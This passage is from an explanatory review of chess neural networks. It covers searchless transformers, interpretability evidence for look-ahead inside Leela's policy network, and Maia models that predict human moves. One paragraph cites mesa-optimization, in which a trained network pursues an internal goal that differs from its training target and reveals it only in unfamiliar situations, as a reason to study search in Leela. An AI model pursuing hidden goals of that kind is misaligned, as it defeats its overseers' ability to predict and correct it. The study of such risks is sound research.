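Ruoss and colleagues also tested their networks on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the network got every move right. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
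| Transformer, 136 million | no | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

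A high puzzle score is weak evidence of playing strength. The largest transformer solved about as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, yet AlphaZero's tournament rating was 171 points higher. Every puzzle has one clearly best line, unlike most positions in a game. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a searchless Leela network further on puzzle solutions alone. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its playing strength fell by 258 points.

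Larger networks did better if they had enough data. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted, matching the training positions more closely while getting worse on new ones. They did not overfit with 100,000 games. Adding layers helped only up to about 16. Ruoss and colleagues had suggested that a deeper network might carry out more steps of the kind of repeated computation that search requires. The levelling off doesn't rule this out, but it makes it less likely that adding layers alone would close the gap to Stockfish.

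### What "grandmaster level" means

The claim that a network can play at grandmaster strength without search is based on 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, in which the largest network reached a rating of 2895. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues reported that the average Lichess rating was 1525 and that a tenth of players were rated above 2000, so the network was far stronger than nearly everyone on the site.

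Blitz favors a network that plays without search, because grandmasters play less accurately in blitz than in slow games, while the network gains nothing from extra time. The same opponents would probably have scored better against the network with two hours each.

The program also had some help from Stockfish. When several moves win easily, they all fall into the top bin, and the network can't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. It also has no record of its earlier moves, so it may switch between winning plans and eventually let the win slip. To prevent this, if the network and Stockfish both rated the network's five best moves above 99 per cent, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. This can't have created a winning position, but it may have saved some wins that the network would have spoiled. People rarely have this trouble, because they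 remember their plans.

Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations for the network's much lower rating, 2299, against other programs on Lichess. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to make mistakes. The human and computer pools also seldom mix, so a rating in one may not mean much in the other. Finally, programs may punish tactical mistakes that people miss. The games support this last explanation. Players of National Master strength and above reviewed them and traced most of the losses against programs to a single tactical blunder in each game. They described an aggressive style with many sacrifices, some of them unsound. In one game the network captured a knight with its rook and rated its own position as better. Stockfish's evaluation contradicted this, and one move later the network's own evaluation did too. A human opponent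 with a few minutes on the clock will often fail to refute such a move.

Miłosz and colleagues call searchless networks "master" rather than "grandmaster". They point out that none of these networks has been tested at classical time controls, and that the only reported games against humans outside Lichess are five against a player rated 2100. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2300 should score 3.8 points in such a match and one rated 2500 should score 4.5, so five games can hardly distinguish a master from a grandmaster.

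Ratings for Leela's policy vary just as much. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) mentions a Lichess bot that used only the policy and passed 2600 in both blitz and rapid, clearly below the best human players. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek ran a bot with a slightly larger Leela network, which should have been stronger, but it rated 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid against other programs. Their bot chose its first five moves partly at random, which may have lost it some games, but the choice of opponents probably matters more.

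The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the original title. The best searchless networks get results like a grandmaster's in online blitz against people, but nobody has shown that they would do so in the long games for which FIDE awards the grandmaster title.

### Leela's transformers

The Leela project soon had stronger searchless networks. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) compared them with DeepMind's largest network on puzzles rated 2200 to 2800. Leela's newest network, using only its policy, solved more of the puzzles than DeepMind's, which scored every legal move.

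*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes the design behind these results, a transformer with 64 tokens, one for each square, that learns how each pair of squares is related. It can connect two squares at opposite ends of a diagonal as closely as two neighbours, which suits chess because a bishop can cross the whole diagonal in one move. On a scale that puts the DeepMind network at 2299, the largest version reached 2347 with its policy and 2385 with its value. The policy version needed about a thirtieth of the computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) raised the two figures to 2374 and 2466 with a later design.

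Search still makes networks of this kind much stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one network's rating rose from 1658 with its policy alone to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move.

A network can evaluate some positions better in one pass than a conventional engine does after a long search. One example from Monroe and Chalmers is a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break down despite its advantage. Leela, playing with search, built one against Stockfish from a lost position and drew. Stockfish had scored the position at +7 in its own favour after examining 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than a hundred moves. Monroe and Chalmers then gave the position to their largest network without search. It put 92.8 per cent of its probability on Kg7, the only move that holds the draw, and estimated the chance of a draw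 at 76 per cent. Search handles fortresses poorly because the stronger side can shuffle its pieces indefinitely without losing its apparent advantage. The network seems to have recognised the structure itself, as a strong player would.

In another game against Stockfish, Leela was Black and could trap White's rook on b3 by pushing a pawn to b4. Without search, the network also ranked this move first, with a probability of 37 per cent. When Monroe and Chalmers removed White's pawn from b2, the trap no longer worked. The move's probability fell below 5 per cent, and the network's estimated probability of a draw rose sharply, even though White had one pawn fewer. This is better evidence than the fortress because only the b2 pawn changed, which shows that the move's high probability depended on the pawn that made the trap work.

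Monroe and Chalmers see long-term planning in a third position, from a game between the grandmasters Nigel Short and Jan Timman. Short walked his king from h2 to g5 to join the attack, and the network chose the same king move at every turn. It had trained on Leela's self-play games, so it was probably not repeating a famous game from memory. But each choice came from a separate forward pass, so the network may have chosen the last step just because the king was already on f4, without having planned three moves earlier to reach g5.

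The researchers chose all three positions, and there are equally striking failures. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examine a position in which White can checkmate immediately with the queen. A Leela transformer gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Such lapses are rare. Miłosz and colleagues tested the same network on thousands of forced checkmates, and it solved 99.9 per cent of those in one move, 92.6 per cent in three and 58.0 per cent in five. One would expect this decline from a player who doesn't calculate, but a program that searched only a few moves ahead would also show it.

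### From "no search" to "intuition"

Searchless play may not be pure intuition, because switching off the search program removes only the explicit exploration of future positions and the network may still do something that resembles calculation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* presents signs that a Leela network uses information about future moves within a single pass.

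Another objection is that both the network of Ruoss and colleagues and Leela's policy learned from a teacher that used search. When Miłosz and colleagues continued training a Leela network through self-play, with no search at any stage, the best version gained only about 17 points. Their run was short, but nearly all of the resulting network's strength still came from imitating search.

Human intuition has a similar history, though. Chase and Simon held that masters see at a glance what they once had to reason out. A player who has calculated the Greek gift sacrifice in twenty games and now recognises it is reusing earlier calculation in much the same way. So a network trained by a teacher that searched could still have something like intuition, but it can't show whether such judgement could develop without search.

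Ruoss and colleagues go further and suggest that their network contains an approximate version of Stockfish's method for evaluating moves. But the network could produce similar evaluations by a different method, just as an endgame tablebase gives perfect moves without searching.

The network of Ruoss and colleagues also chooses moves differently from a grandmaster. It scores about 30 legal moves one by one and compares the results, while a grandmaster thinks of a few moves and never considers most of the others. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that names a move in a single pass. Given the same number of training examples, it was about 250 rating points weaker. They attribute the gap mainly to its training target, which recorded Stockfish's preferred move but not how good the others were. Leela's policy learns from richer information, the share of search visits that each move received.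 In the comparison by Monroe and colleagues, it finished only 92 points behind the DeepMind version that evaluates every move. Strong play without search therefore doesn't depend on comparing moves one at a time, although the stronger DeepMind version works that way.

### More games than a lifetime holds

The networks also train on far more chess than any person could see. There is no reliable count of how many games a grandmaster plays or studies, but 20 a day for 40 years is a generous assumption.

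20 × 365 × 40 = 292,000 games

At 80 positions per game, a lifetime's games contain about 23 million positions. The network of Ruoss and colleagues trained on 530 million positions from 10 million games, which is 23 lifetimes measured by positions and 34 measured by games. Even at 60 games a day, a person would need 11 lifetimes to get through the games. The network also received a numerical score for every legal move, about 29 per position, which no human student gets.

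Monroe and Chalmers had 500 million games of roughly 200 positions each, or 100 billion positions. Their largest network trained for 3.7 million steps on 4,096 positions at a time, so it used at most 15 billion of them, which is still about 650 lifetimes' worth.

These figures are better evidence of how the networks learn than of how they play, since two players can learn at very different speeds and end up recognising the same patterns. But the figures weaken any argument that a network thinks like a human because it plays well. A network trained on hundreds of lifetimes of examples may not need some abilities that a person needs, such as generalising from a handful of games.

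Counting games slightly overstates the networks' disadvantage, since people also learn from books and teachers, and can learn more from an evening spent on one game than from a quick look at fifty. The difference is still large. A person who gets through 20 games a day would take about sixteen months to reach 10,000. When Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on that many games, all but the smallest overfitted.

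## Look-ahead inside a single pass through the network

A network with no search program attached could arrive at 1.Bxh7+ in the Greek gift position in three ways. It may recognise that the position resembles others in which the sacrifice won. It may follow one line, so that information about White's next check, 2.Ng5+, affects the decision to give up the bishop. Or it may compare lines, working out where the sacrifice and a quieter move each lead and choosing the better outcome. Only comparing lines is search in the full sense, as carried out by engines and calculating grandmasters.

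A network can choose the same move with or without looking ahead, so researchers have to examine its activations to tell which it did. Erik Jenner and five colleagues did this for Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They concluded that the network follows a line of moves in some positions, but left open whether it compares several lines.

### Choosing the puzzles

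The network they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Each layer has separate activations for each square of the board, so researchers can examine what information the network stores in a particular square's activations.

Jenner and colleagues chose positions that were likely to need look-ahead, because they didn't expect the network to use it everywhere. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and used a tiny Leela network of 390,000 parameters to remove the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if the tiny network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10 per cent or less and the large network gave each at least 50 per cent. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, to ensure that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5 per cent) met these conditions.

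In one of the puzzles, White's first move is knight to g6, Black's forced reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's follow-up is rook to h4, which is checkmate. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Before the selection, the figure was 47 per cent. The results therefore apply to forcing tactics that Leela already solves, most of them sacrifices, and don't show how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game.

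### Three tests for a future move

The main test was activation patching, which measures how much the network's choice depends on the activations in one place. For a single square and layer, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the winning move.
2. Make a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, that spoils the winning move but barely affects the tiny network's preferences. Run the large network on this altered board and store its activations.
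3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations of the chosen square at the chosen layer with those from the altered board.
4. Measure how far the probability of the winning move falls. A large fall means that the square held information the network needed.

Jenner and colleagues measured the fall in log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the winning move. At layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A move with a probability of 50 per cent has log odds of 0, so a fall of 1.88 takes it to 1 / (1 + e^1.88), or 13 per cent. For comparison, the researchers set aside the altered square and the landing squares of the first move and the follow-up, then took whichever of the other 61 squares mattered most in each puzzle. Patching it lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would take 50 per cent to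 about 37 per cent.

In the example puzzle, the altered square, h6, mattered most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The late importance of g6 is expected, because the policy scores each move from the activations of its starting and landing squares. The importance of h4 is more interesting, because the winning move doesn't touch that square and the rook reaches it only one turn later. The landing square of the reply had no comparable effect of its own, and Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. Perhaps the reply is too obvious to matter.

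In a second test, the researchers examined how information gets from h4 to g6. In a transformer, components called attention heads carry information between squares. Each head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 (64 × 64) ordered pairs of squares, and a larger weight lets more information through. When the researchers patched the network's 360 heads one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's.

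Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero generally had much less effect, but those weights together mattered more than the single one in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move in the game to an earlier one, though information in the network still flows only from earlier layers to later ones.

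Other heads appear to work in the opposite direction, from a future move to its consequences. The researchers found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. If the network uses these heads to work out what a rook on h4 would attack, blocking the information that leaves h4 through the rook heads should worsen its choice of move. In 60 per cent of the puzzles that continued beyond the follow-up, this kind of blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect. This is better evidence than the patching result alone because the effect depended on which piece would land on the square.

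The third test was a probe that predicted where the follow-up move would land. It was given the first move's landing square and compared the activations there with those of every other square. With activations taken after layer 12, it was right 92 per cent of the time on puzzles outside its training set. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights, so most of the information came from Leela's training. The score is this high partly because Leela solves all the selected puzzles and the replies are nearly forced. Only the patching and attention tests show that the network uses the information.

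Together, the tests show that information about the follow-up affects the first move, but not how the network obtains that information. A network that had memorised a pattern such as "sacrifice on g6 when a rook can reach h4" would also need information on h4, and might pass it to g6 in the same way.

### Longer lines and competing moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied similar tests to longer lines in the same network. Cruz reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, so the seventh is the player's own fourth move. The evidence weakens quickly for later moves. A probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one on a random network, and patching that move's landing square had a small effect. Cruz places the seventh move near the limit of the network's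 look-ahead.

The effect also depended on the type of line. It was strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere, as in a typical sacrifice. It was weakest when the player simply captured the piece the opponent had just moved. L12H12 responded similarly to these types whether they came at the start of a line or a few moves later, which suggests a mechanism the network can reuse rather than a separate memory for each combination. But another head, L12H17, contributed more in lines that didn't end in checkmate, so the mechanism isn't fully general. Cruz concedes that the tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

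To test whether the network compares lines of play, Cruz searched more than four million Lichess puzzles for positions in which it gave similar probabilities to two first moves and a high probability to one continuation of each. Only about 600 met all the conditions. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so the network was using information about both lines.

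This is weaker evidence of search than it may seem. A policy's probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises its rival's. The same result would appear if the network scored each move separately, without comparing where the two lines led. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group Cruz presents.

Lin and colleagues found signs of such separate judgement in BT4, a newer Leela network. They broke its activations down into features, units that respond to something specific, such as a square defended by an enemy rook. They then suppressed features one at a time to measure their effect on the probability of a given move, and compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in a position. The overlap averaged 7 per cent, or about 13 shared features. When the network gave one move a much higher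 probability, the overlap was below 2 per cent. Suppressing a feature also affected other features for the same move far more than features for the rival move. BT4 therefore seems to assess candidate moves in parallel, with little exchange between them before the output.

Lin and colleagues also traced how BT4 processed the position in which it ranked a pawn capture above an immediate checkmate, queen takes h7. The relevant facts were present in the network's features. Some encoded that White's bishop on d3 supports the queen on h7, and another marked the squares that Black's rook on f7 defends, which don't include h7. When the researchers copied that rook feature onto h7, as if the rook defended it, the probability BT4 assigned to the checkmate fell from 28.8 to 9.3 per cent.

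Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability the network gave the mating queen move to 91.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower probability with the pawn in place to the network putting too much weight on defence. Someone who calculated one move ahead would see that the queen gives checkmate with or without the pawn. The network encoded the facts that make the move work, but it didn't choose the move by checking the result.

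Whether a network compares lines also matters outside chess, so Jenner and colleagues mention mesa-optimization, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. It describes a trained network that runs its own search for outputs that score well on some internal goal. That goal might differ from the training target, and the difference might become visible only in unfamiliar situations. Jenner and colleagues suggest studying such risks in Leela, since researchers already know what search in chess should look like. Their results do not show mesa-optimization, because a network can follow one line without comparing several to choose the best.

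### Patterns that span several moves

In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. (2024), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, argues that Leela has learned multi-move patterns rather than an algorithm for looking ahead. These patterns would produce all of Jenner's results because they include the condition that certain pieces can reach certain squares later on. According to p.b., a look-ahead algorithm should work on unusual positions, whereas a network that relies on patterns needs to have seen many versions of each pattern.

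To test this, p.b. used chess problems from the German problem society Schwalbe. Composers design these problems to be hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in the games Leela trained on. After checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. kept 1,895 problems in which White had exactly one winning move. Leela's policy ranked that move first in slightly more than half of them.

Leela's value output gave an average winning probability of about 40 per cent when the policy had the right move and about 30 per cent when it didn't, however long the checkmate took. If Leela had found these moves by looking ahead to checkmate, the output should have shown a win. The estimate dropped to almost zero when White was far behind in material, even in the problems where the policy was right, whereas a person who finds a forced checkmate stops worrying about material.

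Leela also found the first move more often in longer checkmates than in shorter ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it were calculating. This is weaker evidence because, as p.b. points out, composers of short problems probably choose more surprising first moves. But on the forced checkmates that Miłosz and colleagues used, a Leela network got worse as the checkmates got longer.

In the comments, a member of Jenner's team replied that the problems may be too hard, and that Leela could often pick the right move because it looks natural, without calculating why it wins. The team had used the tiny network to filter out such lucky guesses. p.b. had considered such a filter but expected critics to say that it selected puzzles on which transformers do badly.

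The two disagree more about what counts as an algorithm than about Leela. The author expects most of Leela's parameters to store knowledge and patterns, and places the network between a lookup table and brute-force search, far from both. p.b. accepts that some look-ahead may contribute, but rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's strength. The experiment covered only one unusual type of position, which is too narrow to support that conclusion. It does show that Leela can choose a winning move without its value output reflecting the win.

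p.b. also proposed a more direct test, which is to train Leela further on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general ability to look ahead should transfer to them, while patterns for defeating an opponent should be of little use. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret, because a network could learn the new task quickly for other reasons.

### Solutions that disappear

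Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann and colleagues studied the same Leela network as Jenner's team. They read off a move choice after every layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing what remained to the policy output. The choices get stronger in later layers, from a rating of 1117 after layer 11 to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

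In 8,648 puzzles, some earlier layer ranked the solution first but the final output didn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen, giving check. After any other move, Black is more than four pawns behind by Stockfish's evaluation. The table gives the probability of the winning move and four alternatives at different depths in the network. The input row shows the probabilities before the first layer, and the layers are numbered from 0.

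| Read after | Qxf1+ (wins) | Qxh2+ | Qc8 | Qd7 | Rd7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% | 13.3% |

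The winning move has the highest probability as early as layer 0, but almost all the probability there is on queen captures, including Qxh2+, which just loses the queen. The early layers seem to favour captures and checks whether or not they work, so the winning move's early lead is not evidence of look-ahead.

The network separates the good check from the bad one in layer 12, where Qxh2+ drops from 23 to 3 per cent and Qxf1+ rises to 88. L12H12, which is in this layer, plays some part. Setting its single weight from the follow-up's square to zero cuts the winning move's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The last two layers then reverse the decision in favour of quiet moves that had almost no support, led by a queen retreat to c8.

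The network sometimes still finds the solution when the winning move's probability falls after layer 12. In a puzzle that starts with a knight sacrifice on g6, that probability reached 53 per cent after layer 12, fell to 33 per cent after layer 13 and finished at 71 per cent.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles because 15 layers amount to 15 guesses, some of which could be right by luck. The results were similar, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The probe for the follow-up reached 79 per cent, compared with 90 on solved puzzles. In forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the solution still ranked first after layer 13, cutting the one weight in L12H12 removed the solution from first place 29.9 per cent of the time. Luck may explain some forgotten puzzles, but it can't explain why so many solutions depended on that connection.

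Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgotten puzzles to a learned preference for safety. Of these puzzles, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead of the solution. When the researchers shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the opponent's threats counted for less, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so playing safe is sometimes correct.

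Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the solution 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the network would therefore have learned the winning move from its training target. Its preference for safer moves probably comes from ordinary games, in which giving up a queen is nearly always a mistake.

### A player with an hour to think

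Leela's look-ahead partly resembles human calculation as Gobet and Simon describe it, in which familiar patterns suggest moves in each imagined position. Leela also uses information about a later move to choose the present one, and L12H12 plays a similar role at different points in a line of play. But no one has shown that Leela forms anything like an imagined position. The experiments found a more limited ability to store information about future moves on squares of the current board.

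A person works through lines one after another, while Leela's network handles all its candidate moves in the same 15 layers. This makes it very fast, but it can't return to an earlier layer when a later one reveals a problem. A player with an hour can follow a line to its end, find a defence, go back three moves and try something else. One grandmaster looked as far as 40 plies ahead, whereas the evidence of look-ahead in Leela weakens at about seven. The number of layers limits how many steps the network can take when each depends on the result of the one before, but it doesn't translate directly into a number of moves, since one recognised pattern can stand for a whole sequence.

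The forgotten checkmate shows how extra time helps. Leela's value output gave Black a 96 per cent chance of losing in the original position, but a 99.8 per cent chance of winning when Sandmann and colleagues ran the network again on the position after the queen's capture on f1. A person who suspected that the capture was good could imagine it on the board and evaluate the new position. Leela needs a search program to do that, and with enough search it plays the right move in the forgotten puzzles too.

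## Predicting the move a human will play

Leela and the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues learned from engines, so any resemblance between their moves and a grandmaster's is a by-product of playing well. Maia and its successors learned from moves that people played, so they are the most direct test of whether a network can choose the same moves as people.

### What a perfect score would be

Move-matching accuracy, the share of human moves that match a model's top choice, can't reach 100 per cent, because people play different moves in the same position. Suppose that in one position 50 per cent of players capture a pawn, 30 per cent castle and 20 per cent retreat a bishop. A model can name only one move, so its accuracy there is at most 50 per cent, which it reaches by always naming the capture.

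If each of those thousand players guessed that the others would play the same move they did, they would be right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38 per cent of the time. A model can therefore predict moves better than a real person by always choosing the most typical move, which no real person does.

The ceiling also depends on the information the predictor is given. If half of the thousand players are rated 1900 and all capture the pawn, while the other half are rated 1100 and split 60 to 40 between castling and the retreat, the overall split is still 50/30/20. But a predictor given each player's rating can be right every time for the stronger half and 60 per cent of the time for the weaker half, or 80 per cent overall. In real games nobody knows the ceiling, because most positions occur only once.

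Accuracy ignores every move but the top choice, so researchers often add a second measure:

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the move played. In the example, a model that gives the three moves 50, 30 and 20 per cent has an average loss of 1.03. A model that gives the capture 98 per cent and the others 1 per cent each has a loss of 2.31, although both are right half the time.

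### Nine networks for nine levels

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained each of the nine original Maia networks on 12 million games from its own rating band. For each band, they set aside 10,000 other games, with about 500,000 positions, for testing. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

Engines did badly on this test. Fifteen versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth, matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves. Chess sites use such limits to create opponents that amateurs can beat, but a weakened Stockfish doesn't make the same mistakes as amateurs. The strongest versions were the best predictors at almost every player level, including the lowest. Leela matched 46 per cent of moves at most, and its accuracy hardly varied with the strength of the players. One version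 matched 40 per cent of moves for players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 alike.

Maia's lowest accuracy, 46 per cent, came from using the 1900 network to predict players in the 1100 band, and it equalled Leela's highest. Each network was most accurate near the level it had trained on, usually one band higher. The 1100 network peaked at 50.8 per cent on players in the 1200 band, and the 1900 network at 52.9 per cent on players in the 1900 band. These peaks show that each network learned something specific to its level. But the 1100 and 1900 networks still chose the same move in 65 per cent of positions, so much of what they learned is common to players of very different strength.

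### Why Maia doesn't show that people don't search

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried adding Monte Carlo tree search to Maia. Just ten simulations per move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Maia's better predictions without search don't necessarily mean that people choose their moves without calculating.

The result depends on how the search is set up. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, ran 50 simulations per move on the same Maia networks and varied how far the search could depart from Maia's own preferences. Each simulation follows the move with the highest score:

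score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability Maia gives it, N is the number of simulations so far, and n is how many of them tried this move. The constant c sets the weight of P. Suppose that after 16 simulations, nine have tried a move with P = 0.6 and Q = 0.1, and five have tried a move with P = 0.2 and Q = 0.4. With c = 5, the scores are 1.30 and 1.07, so the search next tries the first move, which Maia rates as more probable. With c = 1, the scores are 0.34 and 0.53, so it tries the second, which seems to lead to better results.

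With a suitable c, search made all three tested networks more accurate. The 1900 network improved from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent, the 1500 network from 52.4 to 52.9 and the 1100 network from 51.1 to 51.3. With c at 0.5, the 1100 network fell to 47.4 per cent. The gains were small but clearly larger than the margin of error. They grew with the players' rating, and the best setting for the 1900 network gave the search more freedom than the best settings for the weaker ones. One would expect both findings if stronger players calculate more.

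Maia's playing strength supports the same conclusion. Jacob and colleagues note that the 1900 network plays clearly worse than the people it imitates, except in bullet games, where players have almost no time to calculate. Imitation alone shouldn't cause this weakness, because a network that always chooses the typical move avoids many of the blunders individual players make, and the weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they learned from.

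Even without these results, Maia's accuracy would be little evidence of how people choose moves. A player who calculates the Greek gift sacrifice for five minutes and a player who sees it at a glance leave the same record, 1.Bxh7+. A network trained on such records can learn to predict moves that people found by calculating, without doing any calculation itself. The gains from search also do not show that people run anything like 50 simulations, since a search can correct a network's errors in ways that have no counterpart in human thought.

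### One network for every level

The nine networks were trained separately, so their predictions could change erratically from one level to the next. They might predict that a 1300 player finds the right move, a 1400 player blunders and a 1500 player finds it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives both players' ratings. The probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27 per cent of sampled positions, compared with 1 per cent for the original networks.

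Maia-2 also predicted human moves better. Averaged over three groups of players, it matched 53.3 per cent of their moves in rapid games, compared with 51.4 per cent for the best single Maia network, 44.5 for the best Leela version and 40.4 for the best Stockfish version.

Unlike the original, Maia-2 uses only the current position. In principle that is enough to find the best move, but later work suggests that earlier moves have more than the small effect on human choices that Tang and colleagues expected. When Monroe and colleagues removed the earlier positions from the input to a small version of its successor, Maia-3, accuracy fell from 55.4 to 54.0 per cent. The loss was greatest for weak players, probably because their earlier moves reveal what they are planning and how carefully they play.

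Maia-3 uses the Chessformer design, which Monroe and colleagues also used for Leela. Each of its 64 tokens represents one square and encodes what stood there in the current position and the previous seven, and both players' ratings. The researchers trained it on Lichess blitz games played between January 2023 and July 2025. Most players on the site have middling ratings, so they sampled the games to give each rating band about equal weight.

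Researchers tested Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from blitz games of 2022, a set compiled for a rival model, Allie. The largest version of Maia-3, with 79 million parameters, matched the human move in 57.1 per cent of positions. Allie reached 55.9 per cent with search and 55.7 per cent without it. Maia-2 reached 52.0 per cent, and the original Maia reached 51.6 per cent when the researchers used the network closest to each player's rating. GPT-3.5, a general language model, scored 53.7 per cent when given the moves of the game so far, more than either earlier Maia model.

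Scores from different tests are hard to compare. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports 55.2 per cent accuracy for a network of 15 million parameters that uses the last 20 moves and the clock. That is lower than Maia-3's figure, but Otter's test consisted of rapid games. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, ran Allie without search on several collections of games. Its accuracy on those that didn't focus on openings varied from 53.9 to 57.3 per cent, a range wider than the gap between Allie and Maia-3.

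### A 25 per cent improvement?

*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess by 25%* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain. Skidanov and colleagues wrote textbook principles into a program, whereas Maia learns what matters in a position without being given such rules. The program counts how often each type of piece has moved and tracks strategies such as controlling the centre, castling early and keeping the queen at home. Simple statistical models then use these features to predict moves. The models needed only 5,000 games, all between players rated 1200 to 1600, and covered only the opening.

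The models answered yes or no to whether the player had made a particular move, and they were right 80 to 84 per cent of the time. Skidanov and colleagues compare this with 47 to 53 per cent for Maia, which they had retrained on openings. But Maia's figures are evidently for picking one move out of all the legal ones, since they would be no better than chance on a yes-or-no question.

Skidanov and colleagues balanced their data so that played and unplayed moves were equally common, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. In a real position with 30 legal moves, a model that classifies both kinds correctly 82 per cent of the time would label the played move as played 82 per cent of the time, but it would also label about five of the 29 others as played. Choosing at random among the moves labelled as played would give the right one only about 15 per cent of the time.

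The conversion also works in reverse. Otter's five most probable moves include the played one 91 per cent of the time. If it classified those five as played and the other 25 as unplayed, it would correctly reject about 86 per cent of the unplayed moves and score about 88 per cent on balanced data. Otter's games aren't limited to openings or to the same ratings, so this doesn't prove that it would do better in a direct comparison, but it shows that 80 to 84 per cent is not exceptional.

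Skidanov and colleagues also trained models to weigh the legal moves against one another, which they consider closer to how people decide, but these models couldn't match Maia. Their features are still easier to interpret than a network's activations, but the 25 per cent figure comes from comparing two different tasks.

### How well it works for strong players

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested Maia-2 and two sizes of Maia-3 on the same positions from Lichess rapid games:

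| Lichess rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3, 23 million parameters | Maia-3, 79 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
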